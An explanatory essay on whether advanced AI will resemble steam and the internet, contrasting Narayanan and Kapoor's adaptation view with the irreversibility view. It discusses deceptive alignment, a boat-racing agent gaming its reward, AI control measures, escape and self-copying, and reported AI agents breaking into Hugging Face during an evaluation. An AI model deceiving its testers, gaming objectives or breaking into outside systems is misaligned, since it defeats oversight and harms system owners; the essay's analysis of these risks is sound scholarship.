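# Is advanced AI a tool like the steam engine or the internet? The dispute over learning from failure

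## What the comparison with steam and the internet claims

Economists, executives and politicians often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with the steam engine, electricity or the internet. Those technologies did a good deal of damage as they spread through nearly the whole economy, but people found out what was going wrong and fixed much of it. Computer scientists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about whether the most capable AI systems will follow the same course, and in particular whether people can learn from failure as they did with steam.

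When the boiler of a nineteenth-century steamboat exploded, it killed people on board and nearby. Engineers elsewhere survived to examine the wreck and build a safer boiler, and legislators to demand inspections. If people permanently lost control over an AI system capable enough to stop them from regaining it, some of them might understand exactly which mistake had caused the loss, but nobody could apply the lesson.

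The *adaptation view* is that AI's harms will be gradual and repairable enough for society to handle through ordinary learning and policy. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The *irreversibility view* is that one failure of a sufficiently capable AI could be permanent, so people cannot rely on trial and error. Its most prominent advocates are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

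Both sides expect AI to bring major changes. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, but the word has misled some readers about how much change they expect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from the study of economic growth. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, by the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992; *Journal of Econometrics*, 1995), proposed three properties that distinguish such a technology from others. It is pervasive, meaning that it spreads to most sectors. It keeps improving, which the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau later said should keep lowering costs. It also leads to further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam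 power was first used to pump water out of mines and later drove mills, ships and locomotives. Engineers made it more efficient over more than a century, and it made the railway possible. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines and the internet among its examples, along with the factory system, electricity and semiconductors.

AI plausibly has all three properties, and someone who holds the irreversibility view can accept this. None of the properties concerns safety. A technology can spread everywhere, improve for a hundred years and prompt thousands of inventions whether its worst accident is minor or catastrophic. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology is therefore evidence of its likely economic reach, but leaves open whether people can repair its failures. To conclude that they can, one also has to assume that technologies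 with similar economic effects fail in similar ways. Support for that assumption has to come from the history of accidents or from facts about AI itself.

The property of continual improvement also covers two different processes. Engineers improved steam engines, whereas AI systems could do part of this work themselves and speed up the development of their more capable successors, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) contrasted AI with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out recursive self-improvement, but they think a gradual increase in the automation of AI research is more likely than a sudden break.

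### Tools, agents and the ways of restraining them

A *tool* acts only when a person uses it, and only in the way they use it. An *agent* chooses its own steps towards a goal. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a supplier, reads the draft and sends it herself is using a tool. If she tells a system to find her a cheaper supplier, and it searches the web, writes to a dozen firms, compares their offers and places an order, the system is acting as an agent, because it chose the steps towards the goal she set. The same model can serve as either, and which one it is depends a lot on the software around it and what that software lets it do.

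Several commentators object to the vocabulary used to describe AI agents. According to Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, an agent is really a program that runs tool calls in a loop. The model sends a request to another program, such as a search engine, receives the result and produces the next request. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, warned that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" introduce assumptions about sentience without argument. Both cautions are fair, and the definition of an agent used here is compatible with them because it requires no feelings or awareness. But a loop of tool calls still takes steps that nobody specified in advance and that the person who set the goal may not foresee. A steam engine doesn't present this difficulty because it doesn't choose its steps.

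People have two broad ways of keeping such a system safe. *Alignment* means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. *Control* means limits, monitoring and permissions that are meant to keep an AI safe even if it is not aligned. An employer relies on both with her staff: she hires people she trusts, and she still requires two signatures on a large cheque. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contains a long list of controls that engineers already use elsewhere. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets only the access that its task needs. Circuit breakers halt a system when it passes a safety threshold. Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Designers can also arrange matters so that people are able to undo what the system does. (In the phrase "loss of control" the word has its wider, everyday sense: people no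 longer have the final say.)

Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in this kind of control and little in alignment. They say that people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone can keep such a system from acquiring power and therefore focus on giving it the right aims instead.

The dispute depends most on the last pair of terms. After a *reversible failure*, people can restore what they lost, or at least regain control and carry on. After an *irreversible failure*, they can do neither. Both terms describe the effect on a whole society. A boiler explosion that killed passengers was irreversible for them and their families, but it counts as reversible in this dispute only because the society around them could still compensate, investigate and rebuild. A reversible failure can therefore be very harmful, and an advocate of the adaptation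 view can count failures that kill a great many people among those from which society learns.

Irreversible harm can also happen gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe would be an open takeover by a system that nobody could control, while an accumulative one would build up from many smaller harms as vulnerabilities multiplied and political and economic institutions eroded. Narayanan and Kapoor take such slow harms very seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. If Kasirzadeh is right that they could be, defenders of the adaptation view must show both that AI's effects will arrive gradually and that people can repair the damage.

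### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. They are right to make this explicit, because people who say AI is "just like the internet" usually assert all three without noticing.

The description, the prediction and the prescription need different evidence. In May 2026, Thompson pointed out that US output was growing at an average rate, that unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were still rising among radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. These facts support the description. They support the prediction only to the extent that later systems will resemble present ones, and they support the prescription only insofar as they support the prediction. The description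 is also less secure than it was in April 2025, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into an outside company's servers during an evaluation.

An invented case shows how the description of AI as a tool can be accurate even when the policy based on it is wrong. A software company uses an AI system to write code for its website, and programmers review the changes. Occasionally a bad change gets through, the site goes down for ten minutes, and the programmers restore the previous version. Here AI is a tool, its faults do little damage, and the sensible policy is to release, watch and repair. Some years later the company applies the same policy to a far more capable successor. Nobody reviews its changes any more because review takes too long, and the system now administers the backups as well as the website. The first serious fault destroys both. The managers were right about the earlier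 system, but their policy failed because it depended on an unexamined prediction that later systems would leave the means of repair intact.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the managers in this story are unrealistically careless, because organisations trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well at minor ones. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how organisations behave, and it needs evidence.

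Prominent people on both sides accept that the right policy depends on how AI is expected to develop. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that if AI were going to transform the economy in a year or two, ordinary policies such as retraining workers would be useless, because nothing could happen fast enough. He expects the change to take decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that if the technology advances as much as he thinks it will, people cannot treat it as a normal technology. The two men could agree that rapid, far-reaching progress would require unusual policies and still recommend opposite ones, because they disagree about how fast and how far AI will advance.

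The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recently had the same disagreement. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has surpassed the one before, and that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just below human ability. Pinker's point about observation suggests a limit on how quickly a system could acquire power, but we can't tell where that limit lies from his point or from Alexander's trend.

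A prediction can also be correct without being enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. Decisions have to account for other outcomes too, just as a town whose river stays within its banks in most years still has to decide what to do about floods.

### Three kinds of imperfection

Defenders of the comparison often add that no technology is perfect and that society has always lived with faulty ones. But AI systems can be imperfect in at least three ways, and tolerating one does not commit anyone to tolerating the others.

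The most familiar kind of failure is a wrong output. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that the tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on information from after the moment of prediction. The error endangered patients, but researchers could find it in an ordinary way, by comparing the predictions with what then happened to the patients.

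Safeguards can be imperfect too. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor call this training extremely brittle. They doubt that anyone can fix it, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or from a fraudster who wants an employee's password. They would instead put the main defences in email filters, browser protections and staff training. How much imperfection is tolerable depends on the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent. Missed spam is a nuisance, but a failure in the safeguards around a system that could disable a power grid would be far more serious.

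Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from accidents and from misuse, in which a user means harm. A misaligned system works as designed or instructed, but the design or instruction failed to capture what people wanted. Their mildest example is a program that developers trained to win points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Anyone watching the screen could see the fault. In a harder case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system appears aligned while people test it and behaves otherwise once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and they regard it as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Deceptive alignment is a problem for the comparison with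 steam because learning from failure requires a failure that people can see, and a deceptively aligned system, unlike a cracked boiler, behaves differently when people test it.

Real events can involve more than one of these imperfections, and observers then disagree about which to blame. After the 2026 break-in, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed a lack of proper restrictions on the agents. The software executive Vishal Sikka, in Business Today's *AI ending humanity is nonsense*, blamed poor instructions. Better barriers would address the problem Higgins identified, but they would not close the gap between what people ask for and what they want, which is the problem Sikka's explanation points to.

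### How the dispute took shape

The argument is older than today's chatbots. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for disasters that humanity would not survive. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could avoid much of the danger by building AI as a tool rather than an agent, and Yudkowsky replied. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Two rival forecasts appeared within a fortnight of each other in April 2025. One was "AI 2027", in which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined superintelligence arriving within a few years, and the other was "AI as Normal Technology". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Between May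 and late July 2026, by Olson's dating, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. That September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could destroy the human race, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, citing the attacks and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

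## The case for treating AI as a technology society adapts to

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree that danger depends mainly on how capable the newest models are, which is the premise behind a coordinated slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed. In their view, a model in a laboratory has little effect on anybody until a company builds a product from it and people rearrange their work or lives around that product. Those steps take a long time, and they give people most of their chances to prevent harm.

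### From invention to everyday use

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. *Invention* means developing new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* means developing products that use those methods. *Adoption* occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. In an example from the law blog Jotwell, developers create a new language model, a company uses it in a better legal research tool, and somebody then has to convince large numbers of law firms to use the tool.

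Legal work also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor expect practical effects to lag behind progress in models. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but they think this is very little evidence of whether it could practise law. The exam rewards recalling memorised information, which language models do very well. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and good lawyers disagree about how to do it, so no test can simply mark the answer right or wrong. Yet automating the tasks that are hardest to test would change the profession most.

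In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan separated early adoption by individuals from later adaptation by institutions. He gave each stage its own measure and obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of models) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
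| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Systems can do a task before they can do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slow wherever an AI has to learn from real experience and its errors lose people money or damage their health, as it was for self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how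 much engineers could expand the driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry and sometimes in each firm.

The adaptation stage can take even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

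In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so individuals, organisations and governments have many points at which to intervene. If an AI system is designed to recommend which hospital patients to treat first, for example, a regulator can refuse to approve it, the hospital can restrict it to giving advice, doctors can overrule it, and a court can award damages to a patient the system harmed. None of them needs to slow down AI research, and if one makes a mistake, another may catch it.

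This reasoning explains why Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when many readers, disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025, became more sympathetic to their view. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so one model's performance, good or bad, shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Their view therefore doesn't have to change with each release, but it is also harder to refute by looking at models. They have, however, made some predictions that events could prove wrong.

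The stages do not slow everyone equally. In a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption by an organisation. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They had already written in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader could sensibly accept one and reject the other.

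Developers can also do harm before they have a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no customer, regulator or hospital involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that anyone who connects an agent to the internet has deployed it. By that definition, risk still arises at deployment, but the only people able to intervene beforehand may be employees of one company.

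### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, common among people who fear superintelligence, of a scale of intelligence that runs from mice through humans to machines far above us. They argue that nobody has a good way to measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that safety depends on *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools now let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, we are already "superintelligent".

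If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, human ability has no fixed ceiling for AI to pass, because AI is one of the tools that raise that ability. The relevant contest is then between an AI and people using AI, and they doubt that the AI would win it in most fields. It also follows that a capable system does not become powerful automatically. It needs access to accounts, machinery, money or other people's trust, which its operators can withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to prevent those capabilities from turning into power.

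Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savannah under no pressure to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think that human forecasters are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise. They argue that today's forecasters owe their skill to polling data, training and software, and that better tools will improve them further. This answers the point about biology well, but it doesn't settle whether people working with AI will go on contributing anything. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. They regard chess as unusual because rapid calculation decides so much of it. When other work demands superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers automate only the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. Their argument therefore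 depends heavily on whether most tasks are unlike chess, a factual claim that Narayanan made in one line of his World Bank slides.

The emphasis on power also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others do about recursive self-improvement. According to the guide, many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its design. An AI that rewrote its own code might become much better at chemistry, but patients in a drug trial would take just as long to recover, and a bank would still have to decide whether to let it authorize payments. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns.

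The words in brackets, "and should be", matter because some of these limits are choices. The length of a drug trial depends on how human bodies work, and no software company can change it by being careless. The bank's refusal is a decision, which the bank can reverse the day a competitor does. Limits like the bank's hold only while people choose to maintain them, so they are more a description of the work that safety requires than a reason to expect safety. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

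### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that if AI becomes more capable and people keep power over it, a rising share of jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying exactly what it should do. They think work has changed as drastically in the past. Most work was manual labour before the Industrial Revolution, and today many factory workers monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns.

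They borrow an example from Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers. A driver inspects the truck twice a day, keeps food at the right temperature, guards valuable goods, makes repairs, handles paperwork and talks to customers. A computer that can steer a truck down a motorway does only part of this job, and the rest is harder to automate.

In his interview with Mounk, Narayanan described office work as a sandwich. Roughly a third of a software engineer's work is deciding what to build, a third is writing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. He said that AI now writes most of the code but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, because the outer layers, deciding and delivering, have expanded to fill the time saved.

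Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to control AI through audits, automatic monitoring and rules for when a system must refer a decision upwards. They think commercial pressure will favour these controls, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They don't expect a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would soon start approving without checking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They cite self-driving cars as evidence that the market rewards safety. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the market leader, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

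In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss social media, which fits the adaptation view less well. Social media companies also competed hard, but neither customers nor regulators made them put safety first. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how easily people can trace a harm to a product. After a car crash, investigators can usually establish whether the vehicle failed, and if it did, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which social ills to blame on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is an important qualification to the adaptation view, because people may fail to learn from a gradual and repairable harm if they can't tell what caused it.

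Other critics doubt that humans will keep their jobs supervising AI. Mounk suggested that new companies built around AI could do without much of the human judgement that existing firms need. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, had yet to hear why AI would be unable to do whatever a human can, "including manage other AIs." Narayanan and Kapoor agree that firms will always be tempted to remove human checkpoints, but expect the resulting safety problems to restrain firms. This would work only if the problems appear early and cost a firm more than it saves by removing the checkpoints.

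### Jet engines and the case for trial and error

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of engineering. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he mocked the idea that developers would switch on a superintelligent system and lose control of it. He compared this to somebody in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests, putting a thousand people on board and hoping it didn't explode. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine-tuning, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

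LeCun also told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers need a design before they can find its faults. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as predicting "a process of iterative refinement" in which mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

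TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun could accept that correction and keep his argument, because the crashes, like the boiler explosions, left plenty of people alive to learn from them. The comparison can't establish that the same would be true of AI failures, and LeCun came close to saying so himself. He told TIME that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off," although he thought that belief was "a big jump to make."

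His reasons for thinking it a big jump are mostly unrelated to jets. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social species and has no necessary connection with intelligence. He also proposes to build objectives and guardrails into future systems so that they cannot produce an output that violates them. And he trusts developers to stop. In remarks that 21st Century Chronicle republished, he said that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it." A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, which covers an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, thought the two really disagreed about how much warning developers would get and how reliably companies such as Meta would then stop.

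LeCun therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more on the conclusion than on the reasons. He wants the main safeguards built into the machine, whereas they rely mainly on safeguards outside it. He also has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he compared future scientists to doctoral supervisors who direct brilliant students, and said that people would remain the boss even of systems that are better at research than they are.

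The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument for trial and error decades earlier, without reference to AI. According to *Carrying the Fire*, his book *Searching for Safety* (1988) opens with two basic approaches to managing risk, "trial and error, and trial without error." A society that practises trial and error lets people try new things, watches for damage and corrects it. Wildavsky called this *resilience*, the ability to learn from mistakes and recover in better shape. He called trial without error *anticipation*, because a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them, forbidding a new thing until its advocates can show that it will do no harm.

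Katzman (1988), in *Book Reviews*, summarised the book's three main claims: people can seldom become richer without taking more risks, people in richer societies live longer and suffer fewer injuries at work, and resilience deserves more credit relative to prevention than it usually gets. Together, these claims imply that caution can be dangerous, since a society that forbids risky innovations also gives up the wealth and knowledge that would have protected it from other hazards.

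In a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (*Trial Without Error*, 1979) denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He wrote that accidents suggest that risk is part of life.

Katzman admired the book but thought the balance harder to strike. He observed that wealth and health go together on average, yet people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. He favoured prevention for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. For unfamiliar ones, whose failures are hard to predict, he thought a general ability to respond to emergencies might give better value. His advice leaves open what to do about an unfamiliar technology whose failure might be irreversible, where prediction is just as difficult but recovery may be impossible.

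Wildavsky allowed exceptions to trial and error. According to the publisher's description of *Searching for Safety* on Contemporary Thinkers, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms, but argued that such measures are usually worse than resilience. Someone who holds the irreversibility view can agree and still consider advanced AI an exception.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

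Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea of resilience to AI, drawing on Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm." This includes steps that governments and companies take before anything goes wrong, both to make damage less likely when a shock comes and to limit the damage that does occur. They don't have to predict whether the shock will be, for example, the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what AI can do for a terrorist.

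The original essay sorts the measures into four groups. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and a fair labour market. The second builds knowledge and competence, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government. The third provides direct defences, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor call these three groups "no regret" policies, worth having whatever happens with AI. The fourth group includes open release of models, more competition between developers and a variety of regulators instead of one. They recommend this group cautiously, admitting that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

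The rival policy is nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. Governments might require a licence to train powerful models, restrict exports of computer chips, or ban "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such rules would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. They also think the rules would do damage, because if a handful of companies supplied every model, a flaw in one model would affect all the products built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Society would also be unprepared for a leak if everybody relied on keeping a capability scarce.

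They also object on political grounds. A free state, they say, should not restrict people's liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count the belief in catastrophic misalignment as one of these. They call such misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could tell us. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and further measurement showed which. They therefore want governments to fund better evidence about AI and to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

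That preference counts against drastic restrictions, which would concentrate power in a few companies and governments for no benefit if AI is normal. It also counts against open release, the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's own programme least compatible with the irreversibility view. Open release is helpful if AI is normal and dangerous if it isn't. They say that policymakers should be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but a government that changes its mind about an open-weight model can't recall the copies.

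### The argument over extraordinary intervention

Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but not their confidence about safety. He argued that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers can't predict, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling products it considered too dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 is a reply to him.

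Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that officials expect but have not yet seen. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what an AI company may release because criminals might misuse the product. And it bypasses normal government processes, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders. They argue that the more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider US export controls on chips modest, and they think testing models before release under voluntary commitments, if done well, could give defenders useful time to prepare.

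Their central objection to nonproliferation is that it "is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint." Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, and open-weight models, they say, are only months behind the most capable closed ones. To maintain that gap, a government would have to control open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make all these controls ineffective, and the harm would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

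They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. As a counterexample, they mention that Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

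Kapoor and Narayanan propose giving everyone the cybersecurity defences that technology companies already have. Experts would use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to find the weak points first, and governments would pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report flaws. The two are encouraged by earlier automatic tools that found software vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download those tools, but mainly defenders used them, because defenders know their own systems better than an attacker does. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful and recall that, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

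To prevent biological attacks, they would intervene at the physical steps an attacker must take after getting the information. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, authorities would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would use AI to try to make hazardous compounds and find where the safeguards fail. These measures work whether or not an attacker has used AI.

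In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government policy on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that even measures with support on both sides, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, had produced no concrete federal action. They blame a US government in which too many people can block a decision. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which is harder to get than the one signature an executive order requires. The essay is considerably less optimistic than Narayanan's earlier World Bank slides, where he answered the question of how well prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

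This admission weakens the comparison between the two policies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe nonproliferation as real governments would enforce it, with leaks, overreach and mounting costs, and it would be unfair to compare that with a version of resilience that governments have so far declined to build. The chokepoint argument is also an objection only to relying on nonproliferation alone. If restrictions delay a dangerous capability by a few months, defenders can use that time, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge when they discuss testing before release. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, recommended the essay to his readers but disagreed with it. He described the choice as one big intervention against many little ones, and thought that the number of people who must cooperate to achieve resilience was an issue but not the only one.

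### Surviving the first blow

Resilience requires a society to survive a failure so that it can recover. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI left nobody able to respond, bug bounties and a free press would not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in part that smaller failures would come first. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. They also argue for spreading systems and defences widely so that no single failure reaches everything. They concede that a company might grow so large that an accident would "take down civilization with it", and give the example of an AI agent that controls almost all consumer devices and destroys their data. They see this as a reason to break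 up such concentrations of power.

They recommend defences such as secure infrastructure and strict limits on access both against human attackers and against a system that escapes and copies itself. Defenders would have their own AI, and they could examine the inside of the system they were trying to control if researchers learn how to interpret it.

These are reasonable answers to failures that begin small or stay local, but they are weaker against deceptive alignment. A deceptive system would also do well in the minor jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that engineers will learn to detect the deception in time. They openly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, but the first serious harm could easily come from military systems.

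Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that resilience would save a society from an uncontrollable superintelligence. They think such a system is too speculative to organise policy around, and that the drastic alternatives would create their own dangers. In the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong." A government that took this seriously would follow their advice on hospitals and power grids and still want some protection in case they are entirely wrong.

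### Whether "normal" invites complacency

Many people who hear that AI is normal technology take it to mean that there is little to worry about. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to substitute for humans in much of what they do within a few decades, then "normal" is "just the wrong word for this." Some commentators do use "normal" in its everyday sense. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) maintained that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, so normal that it is boring.

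Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable", which points out that cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have worked out from the technology. They expect the same of AI and note that it has already happened. Most observers did not foresee how many people would use chatbots as companions, or that some users would develop what the press calls "AI psychosis" after chatbots kept agreeing with them. The widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI, meanwhile, had not happened by the time they wrote. They think this unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge for governments, because officials must respond quickly to harms they did not expect and cannot rely on forecasts to decide what to prevent.

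"AI as Normal Technology" also takes less dramatic harms seriously. It argues that if AI is normal, then inequality, mass surveillance, the loss of whole occupations and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic risks. In one of his slides, Narayanan advises the audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence." Critics may disagree with these priorities, but Narayanan and Kapoor are not indifferent to AI's harms.

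The charge of complacency is stronger when it concerns speed. Narayanan told Mounk that the normal tools of policymaking can work for AI but must become faster. After social media's first massive effects, he said, it took well over a decade for research to catch up and for policymakers to pay attention.

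## The case that one failure could be final

Researchers and legislators reacted late to the harms of social media, but they could still react. Advocates of the irreversibility view think a failure of advanced AI could take that ability away. Bostrom first made this argument about any disaster that would end or cripple humanity, two decades before chatbots made AI a political subject.

### Disasters that allow no second attempt

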